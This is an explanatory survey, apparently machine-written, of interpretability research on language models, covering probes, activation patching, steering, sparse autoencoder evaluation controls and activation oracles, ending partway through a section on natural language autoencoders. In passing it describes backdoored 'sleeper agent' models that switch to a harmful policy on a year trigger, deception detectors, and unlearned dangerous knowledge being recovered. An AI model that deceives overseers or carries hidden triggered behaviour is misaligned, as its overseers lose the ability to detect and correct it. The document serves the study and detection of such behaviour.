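# Testing interpretability, internal planning, oversight and capability removal in large AI models

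## The four questions and the background they need

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one piece at a time, predicting each piece from everything before it. Its developers choose the data and the training procedure, but nobody writes the rules that the finished network follows. Training produces billions of numbers, called weights, which determine the model's behaviour. Most people judge a model by its answers, but interpretability research examines the computation that produces them. Two related fields are also concerned with what can't be seen in a model's answers. Scalable oversight studies how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves, and unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a model after training.

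Researchers in these fields ask four questions that a model's answers alone cannot settle.

One question is whether we can trust the tools that read a model's internals. When a deception detector fires on a chat model, the model may be deceiving its user, or the detector may be responding to the topic of the conversation. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), points out that finding out whether such an alarm is false requires intervening on the model's internals.

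Does a model plan ahead? In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) give the example of a model that receives the line "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and completes the couplet with "and hoped that dawn would end the night". The couplet alone doesn't show whether the model represented "night" before it produced "and" or found a rhyme only at the end of the line.

Can a person supervise a model that is more capable than they are? *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this question with an example from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. A group with no medical training tries to get sound medical advice from a language model without consulting a clinician or the medical literature. The model was trained on far more medical research than any doctor has read, but also on plenty of debunked research and amateur opinion,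 and the group can't directly tell which of these an answer is based on.

Can a developer remove a chosen capability from a model? After unlearning, a model may score no better than chance on a test of dangerous biology. The knowledge could be gone from the weights, or the model could have only stopped showing it. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) recovered much of the knowledge that earlier unlearning methods had supposedly erased.

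### How a transformer produces a token

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each. It then passes these lists through a stack of layers. The list that a layer computes for one token is called an activation. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies a 32-layer model in which each activation has 4,096 entries. One token therefore produces 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers, and a prompt of 1,000 tokens produces about 131 million, which is too many for a person to read.

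A layer does not overwrite the activation it receives. It computes something and adds the result, so every token carries a running sum from the bottom of the stack to the top. Researchers call this sum the residual stream. If $h_\ell$ stands for the sum after layer $\ell$, then

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell .$$

One of the two added terms comes from the attention heads, several to a layer, which move information between tokens. The other comes from the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on one token at a time (*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, 2025).

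An attention head computes a "query" for the current token and a "key" for that token and each earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more weight its token gets, and the weights sum to one. The head then mixes information from all those tokens in proportion to their weights and adds the result to the current token's residual stream. In "The keys near the cabinet", when the current token is "cabinet", a head might put most of its weight on "keys" and so copy forward the information that the subject is plural.

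Heads cannot look at later tokens. The last position is therefore the only one with access to the whole prompt, and the model's prediction comes from there. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the final step as

$$p(\text{next token}) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U \, \text{LN}(h_L)\big).$$

Here LN rescales the final activation $h_L$, the matrix $W_U$ turns it into one raw score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

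A single neuron, which is one entry in an activation, often responds to several unrelated concepts, so researchers mostly look for directions that stand for concepts such as "plural" or "Paris". A direction is a fixed list of numbers, the same length as the activation. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives a measure of how strongly the activation points in that direction. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a large dictionary of such directions, called features, from activations.

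### Decoding, changing and using information

A model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A researcher might show that a classifier can identify the city from the model's activations, that changing those activations changes the answer, or that the model relies on this information when nobody intervenes. Each claim is harder to establish than the one before, and authors easily treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

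To decode a property from activations, researchers train a simple classifier called a probe to predict it. For example, a researcher runs the model on many sentences about landmarks, saves the activation $h$ at the end of each landmark's name and labels it "France" or "Italy". She then fits weights $w$ and an offset $b$ so that $w \cdot h + b$ is positive for France and negative for Italy, and tests the probe on landmarks that she held back. High accuracy means that the information is available, but not that any later layer uses it, a distinction that *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats as well established. Researchers keep probes simple because a complex one may infer features that the network never uses, a risk noted in *Probing Classifiers* (2021). Low accuracy does not prove that the information is absent, since the probe may be too weak to find it.

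Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a model with the corresponding activation from another run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes how researchers do this. They run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations, then run it on "The Colosseum is in" but overwrite the activation at one chosen place with the saved one. They measure how far the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", then repeat this for other places in the network.

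A common score is the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". Suppose this is −4 in the Colosseum run, +6 in the Louvre run and +1 after the patch. The patch raised the score by 5 of the 10 points separating the two original runs, so the recovery is 0.5. Recovery can be above one or below zero, and it means little when the two unpatched runs have nearly the same score.

What a patch tests depends on which run receives it. Putting a good activation into a failing run tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while putting a bad one into a working run tests whether the original was necessary. If two heads both carry the information about the city and either is enough, spoiling one changes nothing, so a researcher who ran only that test would wrongly dismiss both. If the model needs both heads, restoring only one changes nothing, so a researcher who ran only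 the restoring test would make the same mistake.

Steering adds a chosen direction $v$ to the activations while the model generates:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v .$$

The vector $v$ is usually a difference between two averages, such as the mean activation over French landmarks minus the mean over Italian ones. Adding this vector while the model completes "The Colosseum is in" should shift the answer towards "Paris". The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the addition. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) includes a run at $\alpha = 0$, which exposes any difference caused by the software rather than by adding $v$.

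Patching and steering both show influence, but neither establishes what the model does without intervention, because both can put it into states it never otherwise enters. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If ordinary activations fill a disc of radius 1, a patched point that combines the horizontal coordinate of the rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of the topmost point lies √2, about 1.41, from the centre, well outside the disc. This departure is harmless if later layers ignore it, but misleading if it activates a pathway that is dormant on real inputs. Liu and Chen (2026) show in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* that an intervention can produce exactly the expected answer through such a pathway.

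Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, almost surely, no prompt reproduces a steered state. The possible prompts form a countable set, and each produces isolated points in a continuous space, so adding a steering vector to one of those points has zero probability of landing exactly on another. The theorem rules out only exact matches, so a prompt might still come close to a steered state or produce the same behaviour by another internal route. They also searched for matching prompts on three open models and found none, but no search can cover every prompt.

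Showing that a model normally uses a piece of information therefore takes several kinds of evidence. A researcher can delete the information from ordinary runs and see whether performance drops, though an unchanged answer may only mean the model holds a second copy. She can also check whether later layers stay within their usual range after a patch. Liu and Chen built a detector on this idea, but it becomes unreliable when each unit stays in range and only the combination is unusual, a case they leave open.

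### Working without ground truth

Ground truth is the answer known independently of the method being tested. Researchers usually lack it for a real language model, because no one has a list of the model's concepts or a record of which words it represented in advance. So they test their methods on substitute cases where they know the answer, and a study's value depends on how closely the substitute resembles the real case.

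Synthetic data is often the easiest substitute. The researcher generates inputs or activations by a known recipe, and so knows what a tool ought to find. Liu and Chen used a partly synthetic approach, planting hidden pathways inside real pretrained models. Because they could switch the pathways off, they knew exactly which interventions had depended on them. Three of their four families of pathway push individual units outside the normal range, which is what their detector is designed to detect, so they rightly treat success on those as a sanity check. The fourth family is the real test because it keeps units within the normal range.

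A model organism is a model that researchers train to have a known hidden property, so that they can test how well different methods find it. The best-known example is the "sleeper agent", which behaves normally when the prompt indicates the year 2023 and follows a harmful policy when it indicates 2024. According to Barez and colleagues, simple probes detect the triggered state almost perfectly, and the researchers who built those probes attributed this to the wide gap between triggered and untriggered activations. The probes might work less well on a model that became deceptive during ordinary training, because it might have no such gap.

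Oversight studies mostly use tasks with an answer key. In an arrangement known as sandwiching, researchers pick questions that a weak evaluator cannot answer reliably but for which an expert or an existing key can supply the answer. They consult the key only at the end. These experiments cannot test oversight where no key exists, which is where it matters most.

For removal, the natural reference is a model never trained on the data in question, since it shows how a model behaves when it never learned the material. O'Brien and colleagues, cited by Barez and colleagues, trained three models of 6.9 billion parameters, each on 550 billion tokens from a differently filtered version of a dataset. Few groups can afford to train such reference models at a realistic scale.

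### Three checks on any result

One question is whether a measure captures what it is said to measure. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes a probe that appears to read grammatical category from a model's activations. Since "table" is nearly always a noun, the probe may just be identifying the word, which is enough to predict the category. Researchers can test for this with a control task, in which they train the same probe on random labels. If it scores 95% on the real labels and 85% on the random ones, only the 10-point difference is evidence that it reads the property, because it can reach 85% by fitting arbitrary labels. The same question applies outside interpretability. A low score after unlearning may reflect a refusal to answer, and a high score in an oversight study may reflect what the participants already knew.

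Does the comparison isolate the cause? "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" differ in little but the landmark, so patching activations between them isolates the landmark's effect. If one prompt were also in another language, the patch would mix the effects of landmark and language. A test of a steering direction needs a random direction of equal length as a baseline, and a test of a group of heads needs a random group of equal size. Barez and colleagues criticize many papers for skipping such baselines. Technical choices can matter just as much. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that changing the metric or the way of corrupting the prompt could lead to different conclusions about the same model.

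Does the result carry over to other models and tasks? Heimersheim and Nanda warn that patching supports no claim beyond the kind of prompt tested. Testing only some models can also miss a problem that is common in others. Liu and Chen looked for successful interventions that depend on abnormal activity in unmodified models. They found almost none in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8%. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, a search method that they had prevented from using the genuine signal still succeeded, and about 30% of its successes on subject–verb agreement depended on such activity.

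### Who can run which study

The methods differ in how much of the model a researcher needs to hold.

| Access | What it allows | Typical study |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Sending prompts and reading replies | Supervising a model through dialogue |
| Activations | Probing, patching, steering | Checking an interpretability tool; looking for plans |
| Weights | Fine-tuning and editing, plus everything above | Removing a capability and trying to bring it back; building a model organism |
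| The training run | Choosing the data, saving intermediate versions | Keeping a capability out from the start |

Bowman and colleagues gave their participants only a chat window, which suits the oversight question well. For the removal question, however, Łucki and colleagues argue that tests on outputs alone cannot establish whether unlearning worked, and they needed both weights and activations to support that argument.

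The companies that make the leading commercial models sell access to outputs and keep the weights private. Outside researchers can compare the replies of two such models, but to study internals they use models whose weights anyone can download. Ma and Rui worked on the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, up to 70 billion parameters. Anthropic did the detailed tracing of planning in its own closed model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Research on the training run itself relies heavily on a few public projects such as Pythia, which provides intermediate versions and the training text.

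This division limits research on both sides. Outsiders cannot repeat a laboratory's study of its own closed model, and their own findings come from different and often smaller systems. What researchers can conclude about risk also depends on access. A researcher who steers an open model to stop refusing harmful requests has shown what someone with the weights could do. Mishra and colleagues caution against assuming the same danger in a closed product, whose users can only send it text.

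## Checking a feature dictionary against known answers and random controls

Researchers can only train a probe for a property they have already thought of. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary of features without labels, and researchers work out afterwards what each feature stands for. This makes SAEs useful for exploration, but there are no labels to check the dictionary against.

### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation

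SAEs rest on the superposition hypothesis. It holds that a model represents more concepts than its activations have entries, by giving each concept a direction, and that only a few of these concepts are present at any one token. An activation $x$ with $n$ entries would then be a sum of a few directions out of a much larger set of $m$. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, computes a strength for each of the $m$ features:

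$$z = f(W^{\text{enc}} x + b^{\text{enc}}).$$

The function $f$ sets most of these strengths to zero. In the simplest design it is the ReLU, which turns every negative number into zero. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation from whatever remains:

$$\hat{x} = b^{\text{dec}} + \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j d_j .$$

Here $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$. If only features 12 and 840 are active on a token, with strengths 4 and 1.5, the reconstruction is $4d_{12} + 1.5d_{840}$ plus a constant. Training adjusts both halves to minimise

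$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1\big].$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second adds up the feature strengths, which favors solutions with few active features, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. The penalty also shrinks strengths that should be high, so later designs limit activity in other ways. TopK keeps the $k$ highest scores on each token. BatchTopK applies the limit across a batch, so one token can use more features than another, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature. Matryoshka SAEs train nested dictionaries of increasing size.

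The training objective does not measure what features mean or what the model does with the activation. Researchers hope that a dictionary can rebuild activations accurately from a few features only if its directions are right.

In 2024 Anthropic trained dictionaries with millions of features on its model Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI did the same for GPT-4. The activations reconstructed from these features left out a good deal of information, which a researcher who studies only the features can't see. OpenAI found that GPT-4 running on reconstructed activations performed about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

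The usual measure of reconstruction is explained variance:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x-\mathbb{E}[x]\rVert^2}.$$

It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average activation.

### Data with known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether good reconstruction means that an SAE has found the right features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each artificial activation by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. They trained four kinds of SAE, each with 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at once, so every dictionary had the correct size and sparsity. They scored recovery by finding each true direction's highest cosine similarity to any decoder direction, where 1 means identical and 0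 means perpendicular.

When every feature in the data was equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 0.67 of the variance but recovered almost none of the true features. BatchTopK had a match above 0.8 for only 3 of the 3,200, while TopK recovered 99.9%. In a more realistic version of the data, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four designs explained about 0.71 of the variance in that version, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered only 7 to 9%, nearly all of them very common.

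Unequal feature frequencies explain much of that gap. The researchers spread the frequencies evenly on a logarithmic scale from $10^{-5.5}$ to $10^{-1.2}$, a range of 4.3 powers of ten. The most common fraction $q$ of features therefore accounts for about $1-10^{-4.3q}$ of all occurrences. For $q = 0.08$ this is 0.55, so a dictionary that learned only the most common 8% of features would explain roughly half of the variance.

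That cannot be the reason when all features are equally common, where the explanation is geometric. With 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the best match to any given activation has a cosine of about 0.35. Subtracting the right multiple of that direction removes 0.35², or about 12%, of the activation's squared length. Twenty such steps would leave roughly 0.88²⁰, or 8%, of it. This rough calculation assumes an ideal choice at each step, which an encoder that picks all its features in one pass cannot make. But it shows how 20 wrong directions can add up to nearly the right activation.

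Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's better recovery to its hard limit on how many features each activation can use, which leaves training less room for alternative solutions. This helps only if the limit is about right, and nobody knows the right limit for a real model. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes another synthetic experiment in which TopK recovered 98.4% of the features when it could use 20 at a time and 23.4% when it could use 50.

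The synthetic data also have an important limitation: their features occur independently of one another. Korznikov and colleagues argue that correlations would only make recovery harder. They repeated the test on SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark with correlated features. At a budget of 20, the average best cosine was 0.64 for TopK and between 0.31 and 0.44 for the others, even though every design explained at least 77% of the variance. No synthetic test can establish whether a language model's activations are sums of this kind.

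### Dictionaries with random parts

On a real model, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions whose training they had restricted. In the "frozen decoder" version, the decoder keeps its random starting directions and only the encoder learns. In the "frozen encoder" version, the encoder stays random and only the decoder learns, so the inputs that activate each feature are largely random. In the "soft-frozen decoder" version, the decoder's directions can change, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

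They compared these on three common tests besides reconstruction. For interpretability, they had a language model describe each of 200 features from the texts that activated it most. A second model then used the description to predict which of 100 further texts would activate the feature. For probing, they picked the single feature that best separated two classes, such as positive and negative reviews, and measured its accuracy. For causal editing, they replaced some feature strengths on "Paris" with those from "Tokyo" and checked whether the model placed Paris in Japan while still giving French as the city's language.

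On Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, the best handicapped version scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary SAE. It scored 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. The full results for BatchTopK are less uniform than these three comparisons suggest.

| Model and test | Fully trained | Frozen decoder | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
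|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, explained variance | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Gemma-2-2B, probing | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Gemma-2-2B, editing | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3-8B, explained variance | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3-8B, probing | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Llama-3-8B, editing | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.49 |

No single control matched the trained SAEs on every test. On Gemma, the frozen decoder came close on probing but fell far behind on editing, and the soft-frozen decoder did the opposite. With three training runs per version, the trained SAEs were significantly better than the controls in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons.

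The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given true direction has practically no chance of lying within the region the decoder's vectors can reach. This rules out a close match, but a vector can still partly align with the true direction, enough to be useful. Because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, a vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that start. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The soft-frozen decoder can therefore learn a lot, so its score of 0.73 on editing is weaker evidence than a similar score from a fully frozen decoder would be.

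The editing scores on Llama-3-8B are weak evidence either way. The score averages whether the target fact changed and whether other facts stayed the same, so an edit that did nothing would get about 0.5. Every version on Llama scores close to that.

The probing result is more convincing. A dictionary of entirely random directions scored within 0.03 of a trained one, probably because some of the 73,728 features will correlate with almost any concept by chance. Without this control, a probing accuracy of 0.72 shows very little about what an SAE learned.

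### Networks with random weights

Another control randomises the model under study rather than the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models of many sizes and on copies with random weights. The two sets of SAEs had similar reconstruction and interpretability scores in many of the settings tested.

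A random network has learned nothing, but its activations still depend on which token it received. An SAE can find a feature there that fires on the word "Tuesday", and a language model can describe that feature correctly. An accurate description may therefore reveal nothing the network learned in training. Heap and colleagues recommend also measuring how abstract the features are, since a feature for an idea that many different words can express is harder to explain by the input alone.

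### Another seed, and an audit of the benchmarks

Retraining is a simpler check. Two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random seeds should find roughly the same features if those features are real. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) cites earlier work by Paulo and Belrose in which only about 30% of features recurred. The other 70% could still be real, because each dictionary might be finding a different part of a larger true set. But with so little overlap, a feature's absence from one dictionary is poor evidence that the model lacks it.

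Chanin's own study examines SAEBench, the tests most developers use to compare SAEs. He first ran each test five times on the same dictionary with different random seeds. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the scores, two single results must differ by about $3.93s$ for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level. For probing with one feature, $s$ was 0.009, so the threshold is 0.035. The gap between trained and random directions on Gemma was 0.03, which is below this threshold, although Korznikov and colleagues averaged three runs, which reduces the noise. A newer version of the probing test, which uses 113 datasets instead of 5, has a threshold of 0.004.

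He then looked for tests that measure the wrong thing. Two of them remove selected features and measure the effect on a classifier. Spurious Correlation Removal checks whether the removal rids the classifier of an unwanted association, such as one between doctors and men. Targeted Probe Perturbation checks whether it harms the intended classifier more than others. With 500 features removed, scores on both tests fell as the SAEs trained, so the tests would rank an untrained dictionary above a trained one.

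On synthetic data, Chanin also scored a perfect dictionary, built from the true features. It scored lower than 11 of 35 trained SAEs on Spurious Correlation Removal. Scores on Targeted Probe Perturbation, at its standard setting, barely correlated with how well a dictionary's directions matched the true ones. He advises against using either metric.

Probing did better, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 for concepts that the dictionary could at least partly represent. But it stops distinguishing between SAEs when scores are high. With 16 features per probe, almost every trained SAE exceeded 99% accuracy on single features, even though the match to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

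The benchmark is weakest at comparing close variants of one design, which is the comparison developers usually want to make. Chanin trained four Matryoshka variants three times each. Only 7 of 34 measures separated the variants reliably, and 4 of those 7 measured reconstruction, which the synthetic experiments had already shown to be a poor guide to feature recovery. On several of the other measures, a different variant scored best in each of the three training runs.

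### Simple methods for the same job

On tasks with a known target, feature dictionaries have often done worse than simpler methods. If they had done better, a dictionary could have been useful even if its accuracy was doubtful. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Chanin, found that probes built on SAE features did worse than logistic regression on the original activations, including when labels were scarce or noisy. In AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, steering with SAE features did worse than both prompting and steering with the difference between two average activations.

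Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported similar results on a safety-related probing task in March 2025, and said in the report's title that it was giving SAE research lower priority. It still released a second suite of SAEs, Gemma Scope 2, that year.

SAE features sometimes score far below simpler baselines. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a test of whether steering can make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer in a chosen language. A difference of averages on the original activations scored 84.5, and the same method on SAE features scored 42.3. But the two versions steered at different layers, so the features may not account for the whole difference. The choice of baseline can also favour the SAE. Some positive results on text classification compare SAE features with the activation at the last token, and the SAE's advantage shrinks in studies that let the simple method combine information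 from all the tokens.

*Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines* (2026) is a reply to AxBench. Its claim is compatible with AxBench's, because AxBench ranked only the methods it tested, and one better way of choosing or using features would be enough to support the reply. Neither paper shows how useful SAEs are for open-ended search. An auditor who doesn't yet know what is wrong with a model can't train a probe, which needs labelled examples, but a dictionary may still give her features to investigate.

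### Editing one feature at a time

How researchers choose features matters a great deal. They usually pick features whose activity correlates with a behaviour, then edit them to change that behaviour. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) show that how strongly a feature correlates with a behaviour often doesn't match how much editing it changes the behaviour. In an illustrative example they selected afterwards, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Deleting the feature ranked first by a standard importance measure hardly changed this probability, while deleting the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403.

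The gradient gives a better forecast. Deleting feature $j$ changes the activation by $-z_j d_j$. If $F$ is the model's score for the answer, the effect should be approximately

$$\Delta F \approx -z_j \, d_j \cdot \nabla F(x),$$

where $\nabla F(x)$ measures how sensitive the score is to each entry of the activation. Across four pairs of model and dictionary, this formula gave the correct sign in 91 to 97% of cases. Predictions from probes were right in 17 to 35%, which is below one half, probably in part because a probe that reads only the last token predicts no effect for features active elsewhere.

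An edit has to leave the rest of the activation unchanged. Replacing $x$ with an edited reconstruction also discards everything the SAE failed to capture, and that loss might change the answer. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the edit's change to the original activation, $x' = x + \sum_j (z'_j - z_j)d_j$, which preserves the reconstruction error.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied features that respond to only one word, because the expected effect of deleting them is clear. Deleting one significantly lowered the model's score for its word in 178 of 208 combinations of model, dictionary and layer. The size and persistence of the effect depended on who had trained the dictionary. With the LlamaScope dictionaries, the word returned to within twice its former rank in 96 to 98% of cases, while features from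 GemmaScope were much harder to replace. Claims that a feature is necessary should therefore specify the dictionary as well as the model.

A dictionary feature can point in the right direction and still never respond to its concept. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained a small artificial model in which 22 features were well represented. In a well-trained SAE, 2 of the 22 had a closely matching direction that never fired when the feature was present, compared with 17 in a degraded SAE. Some of these failures occur because the model stores two features in opposite directions. A score that ignores the sign counts one dictionary direction as a match for both, but the encoder outputs only positive strengths, so it fires for only one. Adding the direction by hand can still steer the other. On GPT-2 small, the same check found 1 such case among 7 matched features,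 too few to estimate how common the problem is.

Features may also vanish when the wording changes. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, tested TopK dictionaries for GPT-2 on pairs of texts with the same meaning. As they raised the number of features allowed per token from 32 to 128, the chance that a rare feature stayed active in the paraphrase fell from 0.65 to 0.50, while reconstruction improved. This drop would be a fault in a monitor meant to detect a topic, but it is not always one, because some rare features may represent the wording itself.

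### Scores that ignore the explanation

Most interpretability scores depend on one language model judging what another has written, and the test items can reveal the answer. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined results stored on Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing features. In one common test, the judge reads a description and a short text with some tokens marked, then decides whether the marked tokens fit the description. The site had cut each positive example so that the strongest activation was usually on the middle token. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked, ignoring the description, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979. The language models that judged the same items reached 0.838.

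The site does not store the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them from its code. He found no sign that the judges had used the shortcut, although only 16 items per judge could have revealed it. Even so, these items can't show whether a description is good, because a high score is possible without one. SAEBench does not mark tokens in its interpretability test, so this shortcut does not explain why its scores are so similar for trained and random dictionaries.

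Chen also tried a fairer version, in which the judge predicts a feature's activity on text cut at random places. The predictions correlated with the real activity at 0.331 when the judge had the right description and at 0.013 when it had another feature's. Descriptions can therefore carry information, and swapping them is an easy way to check whether they do.

### What a failed control shows

When a random dictionary scores as well as a trained one, the metric cannot tell them apart, and the trained dictionary might still be correct. Korznikov and colleagues call their results a critique of how the field evaluates SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs themselves. Chanin's perfect dictionary is the clearest example of a problem with evaluation, because when it scores below flawed ones, only the metric can be at fault.

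Evidence against sparse autoencoders (SAEs) has to come from tests with known answers or from practical tasks. Three of four SAE designs failed to recover planted features even with the right dictionary size and sparsity, and simple methods have repeatedly outperformed SAEs at probing and steering. SAEs can miss most of the features in the data, and several of the standard scores would not reveal it.

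For a single feature, the cause can also be the description. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for sorting such cases by hand. If a feature fires on texts with nothing in common, the dictionary is at fault. If the texts share an obvious pattern that the description misses, such as a word ending, the description is at fault, and a better prompt may fix it without retraining.

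How far any of this applies to the largest models is unknown.

| Check | Systems tested |
|---|---|
| Recovery of known features | Synthetic data |
| Frozen components | Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3-8B |
| Randomised network | Pythia models |
| Reliability of SAEBench | Mainly Gemma-2-2B, plus synthetic data |
| Editing single features | GPT-2 small up to Gemma-2-9B |
| Stability under paraphrase | GPT-2, with smaller checks on Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-9B |
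| Shortcuts in scoring | Mostly GPT-2 models, with a few features of Gemma-2-2B |

None of these studies ran its control on Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 or a model of similar size. Random directions might do worse on such models. The frozen decoder's explained variance fell from 0.57 on Gemma-2-2B to 0.43 on Llama-3-8B, whose activation vectors have nearly twice as many dimensions, but two models are not enough to establish a trend.

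### The least a new study should report

The controls are affordable for small models. Each SAE in the study by Korznikov and colleagues took about 12 hours on one graphics processor, so their three frozen versions add about a day and a half. They did not test transcoders, which imitate what a component of the model does instead of rewriting its activations, but they expect the same controls to work there. Tools that describe an activation directly in text need equivalents of their own. For an SAE, a study should report at least the following:

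- the model, layer, dictionary size and average number of active features, with results for three or more training seeds and the share of features that recur between them
- explained variance, together with how much worse the model predicts text when it runs on the reconstructions
- the scores of frozen versions trained on the same data, separately for each metric, and of an SAE trained on a randomised copy of the model
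- the result of a simple method with access to the same labels, such as a probe on the original activations or, for steering, a prompt
- for descriptions, the score with another feature's description and the score of the best rule that ignores descriptions altogether
- for edits, the effect of an equally large edit to a random feature, and any change in outputs that should have stayed the same, with the reconstruction error left in place throughout.

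## Reading a frontier model's activations as text

A sparse autoencoder gives researchers a list of features, which they still have to interpret. Two newer tools use a language model trained to describe activations in sentences. Anyone can read these descriptions, but they may be false even when they are fluent.

### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle is a language model that researchers fine-tune to answer questions about a target model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start from a copy of the target. They run the target on a text and save some activations, then give the oracle a prompt containing the layer number, one placeholder per saved activation and a question such as "Is this sentiment positive?" At each placeholder, after the oracle's second layer, they add the saved activation $v$ to the oracle's own activation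 $h$:

$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert \, \frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

The fraction keeps the direction of $v$ and discards its length, so activations from any layer arrive at the same scale.

The researchers train the oracle on about a million examples whose answers they already know. Some concern the instructions the target model received, some are yes/no questions about a text, and the rest require the oracle to give the words just before or after the saved activations. They then ask the oracle about things that never appeared in the training examples.

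An oracle could do well just by recovering the text from the activations and answering from that text, which researchers call text inversion. To test whether oracles can do more, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented biographies of 100 people. They then gave each model only a person's name and asked the oracle for facts such as the person's favourite food. With three open models, the oracles were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for untrained copies. The oracles were therefore getting information from the activations that was not in the text. Most of their answers were still wrong, and they gave them anyway because nobody had trained them to express uncertainty.

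The scoring method also matters. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) found that oracles based on Qwen models often answered "No" whatever the question. On a sycophancy test, one oracle's answers were right half the time, no better than chance. Ranking the same cases by the gap between its scores for "Yes" and "No" gave an area under the curve of 0.83, where chance is 0.5.

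For open questions, they recommend sampling ten answers and keeping an answer only if at least eight agree. In a task where the oracle had to name a secret word, this raised accuracy from 47% to 94%, but only 19% of the cases passed the filter. The filter removes random guesses but not mistakes that the oracle makes every time, which a leading question can produce.

### A round trip through language

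A natural language autoencoder compresses an activation and rebuilds it, as a sparse autoencoder does, but the compressed form is a few paragraphs of text. It doesn't need a question as input. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built natural language autoencoders for several of Anthropic's Claude models in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

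They feed an activation $h$ to a copy of the target model, called the verbaliser, in the place where a token would normally go. The verbaliser writes a description $z$. Another copy, the reconstructor, reads only this description and produces an activation. Training minimises the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert h - \text{AR}(z)\rVert_2^2\big], \qquad z \sim \text{AV}(h),$$

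where AV is the verbaliser and AR the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions more likely if they led to a close reconstruction.

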